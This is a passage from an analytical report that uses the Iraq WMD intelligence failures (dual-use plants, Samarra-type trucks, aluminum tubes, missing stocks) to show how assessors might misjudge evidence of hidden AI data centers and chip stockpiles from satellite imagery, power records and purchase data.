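Now suppose the analyst thinks rebuilding is especially suspicious at a site with a weapons history, and uses a ratio of 5. The probability rises to 56 percent. But that history was already the reason for starting at 20 percent, so the analyst has counted it twice. It doesn't make civilian rebuilding much less likely. A poor country under sanctions tends to repair its existing factories and employ its existing chemical engineers, and in Iraq many of both had come from the weapons program.

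The WMD Commission wrote in its *Case Study* that analysts had in effect demanded evidence that Iraq did not have weapons. Observing a dual-use plant from outside can almost never provide such evidence, because a plant that makes chlorine only for civilian use looks the same as one that also supplies a weapons program.

A plant's weapons history was also a poor guide to whether it could have made weapons in 2003. The chlorine cells were broken, the castor oil plant had closed and Al-Dawrah was a depot. But Samarra Drug Industries, an ordinary medicine factory, had working industrial vessels, skilled staff and good supplies of steam and water. The Iraq Survey Group judged that it could potentially have started limited production of biological agent within a month. Iraq had never declared some of its vessels to the UN. The searchers found no evidence that anyone had modified the equipment for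 weapons.

### How to recognize a data center from above

A data center is easier to recognize than a toxin factory because nearly all the electricity it uses leaves as heat, and large ones need cooling equipment too big to fit inside.

Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centers. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. The cooling equipment usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top, either on the roof or beside the building. The generators stand in rows along the walls. The substation, where high-voltage power arrives from the grid, looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables in the United States. In China it is often inside a plain building and can be recognized only by the cables coming out.

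The search rarely starts from an image. Epoch AI first learned from a newspaper that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Its researchers then searched satellite images of the right county, found buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also use building permits, company statements and other databases. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when a builder clears the land and puts on the roofs, so a large site can be visible long before it opens. Counting fans requires much sharper images, with each pixel covering 30 cm or less.

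### From fans to chips

Once they have found a site, the researchers estimate how much heat its cooling equipment can remove. They use a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates a unit's capacity to its type, its floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They then convert heat into the power available for computing:

**computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / overhead**

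The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model puts their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document.

The next step goes from power to chips:

**number of chips = computing power / (power per chip × overhead)**

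The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network. For many chips, Epoch AI accounts for it by multiplying the chip's own power by 1.74. A chip that draws 1,000 watts would therefore need 1,740 watts in total, and a hypothetical building with 100 MW for computing could hold about 57,000 such chips.

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. The model did better where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, with predictions between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, but the researchers had tuned the model partly on those same cases. Epoch AI estimates that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For the invented building, that means between 41,000 and 80,000 chips, before allowing for uncertainty about the type of chip.

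Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power requires knowing what kind of chip it uses. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW of power for computing and 199,000 H100-equivalents, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would grow by two thirds while computing capacity more than quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. An assessor who measured the power exactly but guessed the wrong chip generation could be wrong about the capacity by a factor of nearly three.

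Mistakes about cooling equipment can be just as serious. Epoch AI's model once gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, given the building's size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. For some sites, the model doesn't work at all. A standard Amazon data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

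These error margins come from places where companies publish a good deal. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it looks at which chips the owner has been buying. For a site in Abilene, Texas, it had six separate sources on power, with estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. An assessor studying a building with no known owner and no public permits would lack most of these checks. An intelligence agency might make up for some of this with secret sources, but Epoch AI's record doesn't show that it could.

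As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. The catalogue consists mostly of American sites, gives priority to large ones and usually leaves out those that opened before 2024. The remaining capacity therefore isn't necessarily hidden, and an assessor learns very little from a data center's absence from the catalogue.

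### A perfect score above 10 megawatts

Software can do some of this searching. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to pick out data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its test sample with a power capacity above 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. It missed all four smaller sites (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW), one of which was a small university cluster.

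An assessor can't interpret a perfect score without knowing how many sites were in the test. A program that finds 20 out of 20 sites could still have a true miss rate as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it finds 100 out of 100, that upper limit falls to 3 percent.

The false-alarm rate matters even more, because a search has to examine so many ordinary buildings. A country might have 300 large data centers and 200,000 other buildings of a suitable size. A program that finds every data center but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings would produce 2,300 hits, only 13 percent of them real. A program that also finds every data center but wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the other buildings would produce 500 hits, 60 percent of them real.

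Koopmanschap and Barten treat Clymer's result as evidence that detection is possible at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but warn that this figure comes from a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

### How the signature fades

Data centers below 10 MW are likely to be hard to identify from outside because they use cooling equipment that many other buildings also have. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

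| Capacity | Power | Likely cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers are on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of all kinds are on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
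| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | A few outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners of this kind are on 43% of buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 m² of floor. A row of tall cooling towers is unusual beside such a small building. If every data center of this size had a cooling tower and 3 percent of other small buildings did, a data center would be about 33 times as likely to have one as another small building.

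At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment is a set of long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at a hospital, hotel or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. The likelihood ratio falls to about 2.3, by the same reasoning as for the cooling tower. The number of candidates also grows as the sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary buildings resemble the smallest ones.

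Cooling equipment indicates how much heat a site gives off, but a rival wants to know how much computing it can do, and the heat per H100-equivalent changes with each generation of chips. At the Omaha site's current ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents take about 119 MW. At the ratio projected for 2028, they would take about 44 MW. That is still well above the level where Clymer's classifier failed, but the same capacity would give off less than half as much heat, making it less conspicuous. A program spread over several sites would be harder to spot than its total size suggests, and one that a state had buried or disguised would be harder still.

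### Three questions about one building

An assessor with a sharp picture of a large building in a rival country can usually tell whether it is a data center, because few other buildings combine rows of fans, generators and a substation.

The picture is less helpful for telling whether a data center holds AI chips, because ordinary data centers also need cooling and backup power. A lot of heat from a small building points toward AI, but it could also come from cryptocurrency mining, which uses specialized chips that run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 mining sites in the United States, some with capacities of up to 500 MW. Construction dates help a little, because a large data center that opened in 2026 is more likely to hold AI chips than one from 2012. The best evidence is usually who owns the building and what they have bought, which the picture doesn't show.

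A worried government most needs to know who uses the chips and for what, but a satellite image is almost no help, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the Omaha site and its chips, yet still lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". AI companies also rent space in other companies' data centers, often under secret deals. Even if the assessor knew the user, the fans on the roof would look the same for training as for inference.

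Identifying a building confidently can make people too confident about its purpose. This was also a problem with the Iraqi images. Analysts could correctly identify a chlorine plant and report that Iraq had repaired it, but still be wrong about why.

### Few suspects in Iraq, many data centers

Iraq had only a handful of plants with a serious weapons history, so analysts knew where to look. Large data centers are common and nearly all have an ordinary commercial use, so the same outward sign is weaker evidence of hidden activity at a data center than at one of those plants.

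Suppose a sign appears at 90 percent of secret sites and 5 percent of innocent ones. If an assessor knows that exactly one of four plants is secret, checks only one and finds the sign, the chance that this plant is the secret one is about 86 percent. If exactly one of 300 data centers is secret and the only one checked has the sign, the chance is about 6 percent, because about 15 innocent data centers can be expected to have the sign too.

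The 86 percent depends on knowing that one of the four plants makes weapons. In Iraq none did, and a short list of suspected plants made that possibility easy to forget. With hundreds of data centers, an assessor is less likely to flag a building just because of how it looks. A false alarm would more likely start with other evidence that singled it out, such as an informant's story, a smuggled shipment or a link to the army. A satellite image showing a large data center where the informant said it was would then seem to confirm the story.

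A data center's history could also make it suspicious. If a government were caught running secret AI training at a site, foreign analysts would watch it for years. The site's owner might later add a building to serve more customers, as other data center owners were doing, and the analysts would have to avoid the mistake earlier analysts made about Fallujah II.

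## Reading activity at a site: tanker trucks and power draw

The repaired plants were at most evidence of what Iraq could make. Analysts needed evidence of activity to conclude in October 2002 that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, and most of that evidence came from satellite images of one kind of tanker truck.

### The Samarra-type truck

The "Samarra-type" truck was a distinctive tanker that regularly accompanied Iraqi shipments of chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War. Analysts took it for a decontamination vehicle, which carries liquid for washing people and equipment if a weapon leaks. When they saw one beside cargo trucks at an ammunition depot in 2002, they suspected that the cargo was chemical weapons.

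According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, satellites photographed trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots from March 2002 until early 2003. At about 11 sites, analysts saw features that they linked to chemical weapons, most importantly tanker trucks. They also saw unusual guards, whom they connected with the Special Republican Guard, a unit they believed protected parts of the weapons programs. At one or more sites, someone had scraped and leveled the topsoil, perhaps to remove traces of chemical agent.

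The strongest case was Al Musayyib, a barracks and ammunition depot south of Baghdad. According to the Iraq Survey Group, analysts had seen a Samarra-type truck there between late 2001 and August 2002, cargo trucks moving munitions with it in mid-2002, a separately guarded area, and trenches near the entrance that looked suitable for washing vehicles.

Powell showed the UN Security Council two photographs of the site. In the first, from May 2002, cargo trucks stood near a "decontamination vehicle". By July, when the second was taken, bulldozers had graded the ground there and at surrounding sites. Powell said the Iraqis had removed "the crust of the earth" to hide evidence of years of chemical weapons activity, and that a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons through the site.

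Analysts took three steps to infer from a tanker truck that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. They first judged that a shipment was chemical because the truck was present. They then reasoned that there were so many of these shipments that Iraq must already have issued chemical weapons to its forces. Finally, they inferred that Iraq must have made more of these weapons within the past year. If an analyst is 80 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it, the conclusion is only 51 percent likely. The commission criticized the agencies for building each judgment on the last without carrying the doubt forward.

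The last step was also weak, because trucks carrying chemical weapons from before 1991 would have looked the same. Analysts thought they were seeing too many shipments for all of them to be old stock, so their conclusion depended heavily on how well they could count shipments.

Their other evidence of production was weak. Informants made specific claims, but the agencies rated none of these reports highly reliable and only six moderately reliable. One informant, an Iraqi chemist, also described a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts dismissed this as absurd but kept some of the chemist's other claims. Another informant reported a castor oil factory that could make sarin. Analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, so they decided the factory could make both.

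In November 2002 the agencies admitted that they had not "identified key production facilities", although they had told Congress that Iraq was making four kinds of chemical agent.

### Why an ammunition depot has a water truck

A tanker has ordinary uses at an ammunition depot, such as supplying soldiers with water and keeping water nearby in case explosives catch fire while being moved. The commission said analysts should have carefully considered both explanations, along with the possibility that the cargo trucks carried conventional weapons. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau later said the vehicle had several uses, including as a water truck for fire safety.

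The other features have similar explanations. Depot crews commonly grade the soil around bunkers to keep fires from spreading, and ordinary shells also need guards. A depot busy with conventional ammunition could easily have had a tanker, guards and freshly graded soil at the same time.

After the invasion, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the US government, re-examined the Al Musayyib pictures, this time with the results of ground inspections and interviews with former commanders of the site. It concluded that the pictures showed "conventional maintenance and logistical activity". At least one Iraqi source said the supposed special guards had been doing odd jobs around the depot. The NGA could not settle everything, noting that some safety measures look the same in an image whether troops are training to use chemical weapons or to defend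 against them.

According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Powell's case for war*, the Norwegian inspector Jorn Siljeholm said on March 19, 2003, just before the invasion, that the "decontamination vehicles" UN teams were sent to find had always turned out to be water or fire trucks. The Iraq Survey Group later obtained two Samarra-type trucks from the area of another suspect depot, Al Miqdadiyah, and found no signs that anyone had used them for decontamination.

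The group's list of the 11 depots is further evidence against treating the truck as a sign of chemical weapons. Analysts had seen a Samarra-type truck at six of them and another or unspecified tanker at three. They had seen no tanker at the other two, which had the clearest chemical history on the list because Iraq had stored chemical munitions there in 1991.

Some of the sightings were also old. A Samarra-type truck had moved with cargo trucks at Al Miqdadiyah in 1994, and one was at An Najaf in 1996. UN inspectors were working in Iraq in both years, and the agencies did not believe that Iraq had resumed large-scale production. If such trucks appeared at depots then, their appearance in 2002 was poor evidence that Iraq had resumed it.

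Iraq also had 600,000 tons or more of ordinary ammunition to move, according to the Iraq Survey Group. If Iraq had really had the 500 tons of chemical agent given in the October 2002 estimate, the filled weapons would have made up less than 1 percent of its ammunition, even if they weighed ten times as much as the agent.

Suppose that one shipment in 100 was chemical, and that a tanker went with 90 percent of chemical shipments and 30 percent of ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing a tanker raises the chance that a shipment is chemical from 1 percent to about 3 percent. An analyst could reasonably start with an estimate above 1 percent at a depot with a chemical history, but according to the NGA, nobody had previously associated Al Musayyib with Iraq's chemical or biological programs.

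The searchers who entered Iraq in 2003 still treated possible decontamination trucks as a lead. The Iraq Survey Group's *Chemical Warfare and the Defense of Baghdad* describes how they used signs such as these vehicles to narrow 104 ammunition sites around the capital to 24. They found no chemical weapons at any of them. This suggests that such vehicles were fairly common around Iraqi ammunition even though the country had almost no chemical weapons. It doesn't show how often the vehicles would accompany chemical weapons in a country that had them.

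### More pictures, more trucks

Analysts also believed that truck activity had increased in the spring of 2002. But the United States had started taking many more pictures.

Until 2000, American satellites over Iraq mainly supported the air patrols that enforced the no-fly zones, the areas where Iraq could not fly its own aircraft. In 2001 and 2002, satellite coverage of Iraq's suspected weapons programs more than doubled because reviewers had recommended paying more attention to those programs. A further expansion over Baghdad and suspected weapons sites began in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice the new truck movements.

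Analysts concluded that activity at Al Musayyib had grown, but some did not know that satellites had only begun photographing the site regularly in March 2002. Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons through the site for at least three years, but for most of that time there were no regular images to compare with those from 2002.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that a tanker is at each of two depots one day in ten, and that this rate never changes. Satellites are already monitoring the first depot in 2001 and start monitoring the second in 2002.

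| | Pictures, 2001 | Pictures with a tanker, 2001 | Pictures, 2002 | Pictures with a tanker, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First depot | 50 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Second depot | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 5 | 160 | 16 |

Sightings more than triple, from 5 to 16, even though the trucks make no extra journeys. Dividing sightings by pictures gives 10 percent in both years. There is no earlier figure for the second depot, so an assessor can't tell from these pictures whether activity there has changed.

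A few old pictures don't solve this problem. If satellites had photographed the second depot six times in 2001, there would still have been a 53 percent chance that none of the pictures showed the tanker. The analyst could then have truthfully reported that the truck had not appeared in any earlier picture of the depot and had now appeared six times.

Counting sightings per picture is a fair correction only if the pictures are timed independently of the activity. If an analyst sees a convoy in the morning and orders three more pictures that afternoon, one shipment can be counted as four sightings. The rate per picture then rises along with the count, even though truck activity has not increased.

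The commission wrote that the extra pictures may have accounted for at least part of the increase, and that it could not rule out that the judgment about a growing stockpile rested partly on this mistake. Iraq may really have moved more ammunition in 2002. It had reason to expect an American attack, and an army that expects bombing is likely to disperse its ordinary shells. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agencies had watched Iraqi units disperse for fear of American strikes, and the CIA found no evidence that the munitions they were moving were chemical.

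The analysts therefore needed to ask whether activity had really grown, and then whether the growth was in chemical weapons. Neither answer was secure.

### What a data center's electricity use looks like

In a search for hidden AI computing, electricity use is probably the closest equivalent to the tanker trucks. Rooftop cooling equipment suggests how much power a data center could use, while an electricity meter shows how much it is using now.

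Most commercial buildings draw much more power at some hours than at others. An office might use 10 MW on a hot weekday afternoon and 3 MW at night. A busy data center's load is high and nearly constant because its computers run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an assessor with electricity records could search them for this pattern.

Unfortunately, many other users have it too. The table follows their comparison.

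| Continuous load | H100-equivalents it could support | Others with a similar load |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cryptocurrency mines, metal smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Medium-sized businesses with refrigeration, telecom equipment or round-the-clock work |

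Even the known data centers are numerous. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated, with only 70 percent confidence, that there were 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW. Their estimate leaves out some Chinese sites and some that companies run for their own use. It also predates much of the recent building boom, so the number today is probably higher.

Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to tell apart from hidden AI computing, since they are also buildings full of chips. The 137 known American mining sites have an estimated total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At the table's figure of 1 kW per H100, the average mine could power 75,000 H100s. With the newer chips expected at Google's Omaha site by 2028, it could power the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s. So a hidden program big enough to worry about could draw less power than an ordinary American mine.

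A satellite picture can rule out some of the other candidates, such as a smelter, which has furnaces and ore deliveries, or a paper mill, which has piles of wood. Koopmanschap and Barten describe power records and overhead images as independent sources that together narrow the search further than either could alone. This is right for a building that looks ordinary from above but has unusual power records. It is less helpful for telling an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine, because the power records and the visible cooling fans then both largely measure the same heat.

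The most useful power record is probably one that contradicts what the owner says the building is for. A furniture warehouse, for example, has no obvious need for a constant 40 MW. Even then, the first alternative to consider would be a cryptocurrency miner avoiding taxes or a ban on mining. Hiding a large load is suspicious but doesn't show what the load is for, just as the committee's concealment of imports for Iraq's chlorine plant didn't show what the plant was for.

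### Who can read the meter

A site's owner and the utility that supplies it are best placed to know its load. To get customer records from a rival's utility, a foreign government would normally need either secret sources or an agreement that gave it access.

Some data centers also generate their own electricity, so the utility may have no record of most of their load. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging companies to supply their own power could make this normal. A private power plant would then be weak evidence of a secret program, but the assessor would still lack a useful record.

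Other sensors could pick up noise and vibrations from a site's cooling fans and compressors, or electromagnetic signals from its computing equipment. Vibration sensors might detect machinery underground, where satellites can't see it. But these sensors have to be close to the building, so they are useful for checking a suspected site but of little use for finding one. Internet traffic doesn't help much either, because the thousands of chips training a model together exchange huge amounts of data over the data center's internal network.

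Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends concentrating on the chips and their supply chain, partly because secret data centers may be hard to detect. It also notes that advances in distributed training will let several data centers work as one. No single site would then need to draw an unusually large amount of power.

### Training, serving users or standing idle

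Even if the assessor gets the meter readings and can establish that the building is full of AI chips, the readings give little evidence of what the chips are doing.

Daily changes in power draw may not distinguish a data center that serves users from one that is training a model. People use chatbots less at night, while a training run can continue through the night. But the owner can use idle chips for research or for customers on another continent. The load may then be as flat as a training run's, even if the owner isn't trying to mislead anyone.

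Scher and Thiergart consider whether inspectors could classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use. They expect this to be difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to evade the inspectors. It might be feasible if the owner gave the inspectors temporary access to the code, because they could record the power draw of known workloads and compare later readings with those records. A foreign assessor who has only a utility's monthly total has no such records to compare it with.

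An idle chip draws less power than a busy one, so a power meter gives some information about idleness, but it can't separate the number of chips from how hard they are working. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, takes 2 kW when busy and 0.5 kW when idle. A reading of 62.5 MW would fit either a building with 31,250 chips, all busy, or a building with 50,000 chips, half of them idle. The second building has 60 percent more computing capacity than the first.

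An assessor who has only pictures of the building can make the opposite mistake and assume that the site uses all of its capacity. If the 100,000 H100s that could do 10²⁶ operations in a month are busy only 30 percent of the time, they do about 3 × 10²⁵. A company can easily have idle chips if it builds ahead of demand or loses a large customer. Reporting 10²⁶ operations as work the site has done would be the same error as treating Iraq's production capacity as a stockpile.

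Idle capacity can be a risk even when it has an ordinary explanation, because its owner could use it for a secret training run without buying chips or building anything. Someone monitoring the site's power draw might see it double within a week. That would be a real increase in activity, which the analysts studying Al Musayyib could not be sure they had seen. But power draw would also double if the owner signed a large commercial customer, which data centers do all the time.

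Suppose an idle site starting a secret training run would show such a jump 90 percent of the time, and a site with no secret work would show one in 30 percent of the years an assessor watched it. The likelihood ratio is 3, as in the earlier tanker example. An assessor who initially put the chance of secret training at 2 percent would raise it to about 6 percent. That may justify finding out who the new customer is, but it doesn't justify telling a president that training has begun.

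### When the catalogue grows faster than the computing

The mistake about satellite pictures could easily recur in a search for data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten reported in their 2026 paper that Epoch AI's catalogue covered 15 percent of the world's leading AI chips. By December it was estimated to cover 46 percent of AI computing capacity. These measures aren't quite the same, but if they were comparable and the world's capacity had doubled in the meantime, the capacity in the catalogue would have grown about sixfold. Someone who mistook that for the growth of AI computing worldwide would have overstated it by a factor of three.

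This would matter most if the search moved to a new country. If an intelligence agency assigned 50 people to look for Chinese data centers, it would probably find many within a few months, including some that had been running for years. A chart of known Chinese sites would rise steeply just after the government had become worried enough to pay for the search. Stokes's proposal to track the inputs to AGI would create the same risk, because a new tracking office should expect to find more in its first year than anyone had found before.

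Data centers are easier to study after the fact than truck visits. A truck's visit to a depot leaves no trace unless a satellite photographs the truck that day, but a large building stays where it is, and older satellite images can roughly date its construction. An assessor who finds 40 unfamiliar data centers can therefore sort them by construction date and check whether building has really accelerated. The chart should use construction dates and list the dates the assessor found the sites in a separate column.

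Old pictures are much less help with activity inside the buildings. Suppose a government obtains a rival's electricity records for the first time in 2027 and finds a dozen steady loads of 40 MW that it can't explain. If the records cover only that year, it can't tell from them whether the loads are new. Analysts had the same problem at Al Musayyib in March 2002, when they began to see the depot regularly and assumed the activity they saw was new.

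## Reading purchases and missing stock: aluminum tubes, growth media and AI chips

The agencies' case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program depended mainly on an order for aluminum tubes. A purchase usually leaves better evidence than a truck's visit to a depot, because analysts can examine contracts, customs forms and sometimes the goods. Analysts had sample tubes to measure and test, but most agencies still misjudged what Iraq wanted them for.

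### Centrifuge rotors or rocket bodies

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminum alloy. They got samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The Energy Department, which has most of the US government's nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely bodies for the Nasser 81, an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

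The table lists the main arguments, as the WMD Commission's *Case Study* reports them. Tolerances are the allowed deviations from each tube's specified dimensions.

| | For centrifuges | For rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suggests a nuclear use | Fourteen other countries use it in rockets, and Iraq had declared using it too |
| Walls | Too thick for a rocket; similar to some old centrifuge designs | Identical to Iraq's own rocket tubes; too thick for a good centrifuge |
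| Diameter | Close to one early centrifuge design | Identical to Iraq's own rocket tubes; too small to enrich uranium efficiently |
| Tolerances | Tighter than a rocket needs | Looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges; inexperienced engineers often ask for too much when copying a design |
| Price | Up to $17.50 each, a sign of high priority | A US manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the tight tolerances |

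The tubes' close match with Iraq's own rocket tubes should have counted heavily against the centrifuge explanation. Suppose an analyst is at first 75 percent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges. The chance of such a close match might be 5 percent if Iraq were buying centrifuge rotors and 90 percent if it were buying rocket bodies. After taking the match into account, the analyst should be only 14 percent sure that the tubes are for centrifuges.

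The size of the order also fitted rockets better than centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory indicated that rotors made from these tubes would enrich uranium poorly, so Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many. An army would have reason to order rocket tubes in bulk, since each rocket can be fired only once.

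The National Ground Intelligence Center, the US Army's authority on conventional weapons, nevertheless judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Medusa, the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The CIA refused in September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

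Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. American analysts called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. But Iraq would have said this whether or not the tubes were for rockets, so the statement was weak evidence of either purpose. The head of Iraq's old enrichment program later told the Iraq Survey Group that rockets would have made a poor cover story, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

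The group concluded that rockets were the best explanation. It found that the tolerances were so tight because the rockets were inaccurate, the head of Iraq's arms industry wanted quick results, and engineers who had no time to find the cause tightened the specifications instead. Some evidence still didn't fit neatly, because just before the war Iraq was accepting poorer tubes made at home and so had hardly needed the better ones. The group attributed Iraq's pursuit of the better tubes largely to bureaucracy and fear of senior officials. An assessor who expects a foreign government to order only what it needs can easily mistake bad management for a secret purpose.

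### How the Energy Department was outvoted

The CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but added that they all agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. Many analysts took this agreement about capability as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its program. A CIA paper on the tubes attributed the rocket explanation to "some" in the intelligence community, then cited the Army center as the national experts who found it "highly unlikely", which would have led a reader to think that the rocket specialists had more or less ruled out rockets.

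When the agencies met to agree on the October 2002 estimate, the National Security Agency and the NGA sided with the CIA, which held that the tubes were for centrifuges. The two agencies specialize in intercepted communications and satellite images, which provide little evidence about how thick a rotor's walls should be. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the tubes, but counting agencies made the centrifuge explanation look stronger than the engineering did.

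The Energy Department then weakened its dissent by agreeing that Iraq had a nuclear program, even though it rejected the main evidence for one. It based this on other dual-use purchases and a report that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. That report turned out to rest on forged documents. The department's analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq wasn't rebuilding. So only the State Department's bureau dissented from the estimate's main nuclear judgment. A president who saw that nearly every agency agreed would not have guessed that the Energy Department thought the tubes were for rockets.

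### What an order for AI chips can show

Analysts could have settled the tube dispute before the war by comparing the tubes with Iraq's rockets. Such a test is seldom possible for a chip order, because a secret project can use the same chips as a commercial data center. Even if an order exactly suits a commercial data center, that isn't evidence against a secret project.

The model of chip gives some information about its likely use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The H20 does relatively little arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory quickly, so it suits inference much better than training. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, with the combined computing power of only about 224,000 H100s.

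An assessor who reads that a Chinese company has ordered 100,000 Nvidia chips should therefore ask which ones. If they are H20s, they amount to about 15,000 H100-equivalents, well short of the 100,000 suggested earlier as the minimum for a hidden program. If they are B200s, a newer model, they amount to about 250,000.

Even an order for the best chips is only weak evidence of secret training. The B200 was the most popular chip on China's gray market in 2025, and that market's customers include ordinary companies. One electrical appliance company placed a $120 million order through a broker. Commercial buyers may also order better chips than they need, as Iraq's engineers did with tubes.

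### Growth media, bombs and the 1991 destruction

Inspectors also use purchase records to look for things they haven't found. In a material balance, they add up what a country made or bought, then subtract what they can show it used, destroyed or still has in a known place. The rest is "unaccounted for".

The method had worked in Iraq in 1995, when UNSCOM confronted the government with evidence of imports for biological weapons work. The imports included far more growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, than Iraqi hospitals needed. After this confrontation and Hussein Kamel's flight to Jordan, Iraq admitted that it had made 30,165 liters of biological agent before the Gulf War.

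But inspectors still couldn't reconcile the figures. Iraq said it had produced 8,500 liters of anthrax, while UNSCOM thought it could have produced about 25,000. Powell gave the Security Council both figures in February 2003 and complained that Iraq had not accounted for even a teaspoonful. The higher figure assumed that Iraq had turned missing growth media into anthrax, but a listener could easily conclude that the anthrax existed. The October 2002 estimate of 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent had similarly assumed that Iraq had turned missing precursors into agent.

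In January 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council about an Iraqi air force document. According to this document, Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but the government had declared 19,500. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent, roughly a quarter of all the agent Iraq said it had ever made. But that number came from comparing two documents, and one of them could have been wrong. The next month Blix warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he didn't exclude the possibility.

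Small percentage errors in large totals can make many items seem to be missing. Suppose a country's records show that it made 10,000 chemical shells and used or destroyed 9,200, leaving 800 unaccounted for. If both totals are typically wrong by about 5 percent, the typical error in the difference is about 680 shells. A gap of 800 would then be hardly surprising even if no shells remained.

The secret destruction of 1991 caused a worse problem, because Iraq lacked the records to prove what it had destroyed. Anything it destroyed without proof stayed in the balance as if it still existed. According to the *Case Study*, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq destroyed its biological weapons stocks itself and probably got rid of its last bulk agent in 1991 and 1992.

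Iraq's account would therefore have had a large gap whether Iraq had hidden the material or secretly destroyed it. The gap was a good reason to ask questions, but its likelihood ratio between those two explanations was close to 1. Iraq's past lies gave analysts a reason to doubt its story about 1991, but they had already included those lies in their prior, and the gap didn't make the lies stronger evidence.

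### Twenty million H100-equivalents

Analysts can apply the same bookkeeping to AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's estimates, start with 20.2 million chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. They call the unit "chips", but it appears to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

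Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI has not yet broken down by company. The remaining 3.36 million are listed as "Other", and their owners are mostly unidentified rather than hidden. Epoch AI also puts some well-known owners, such as Tesla, in this group to keep its charts simple. If owners in this group averaged 5,000 H100-equivalents, there would be about 670 of them.

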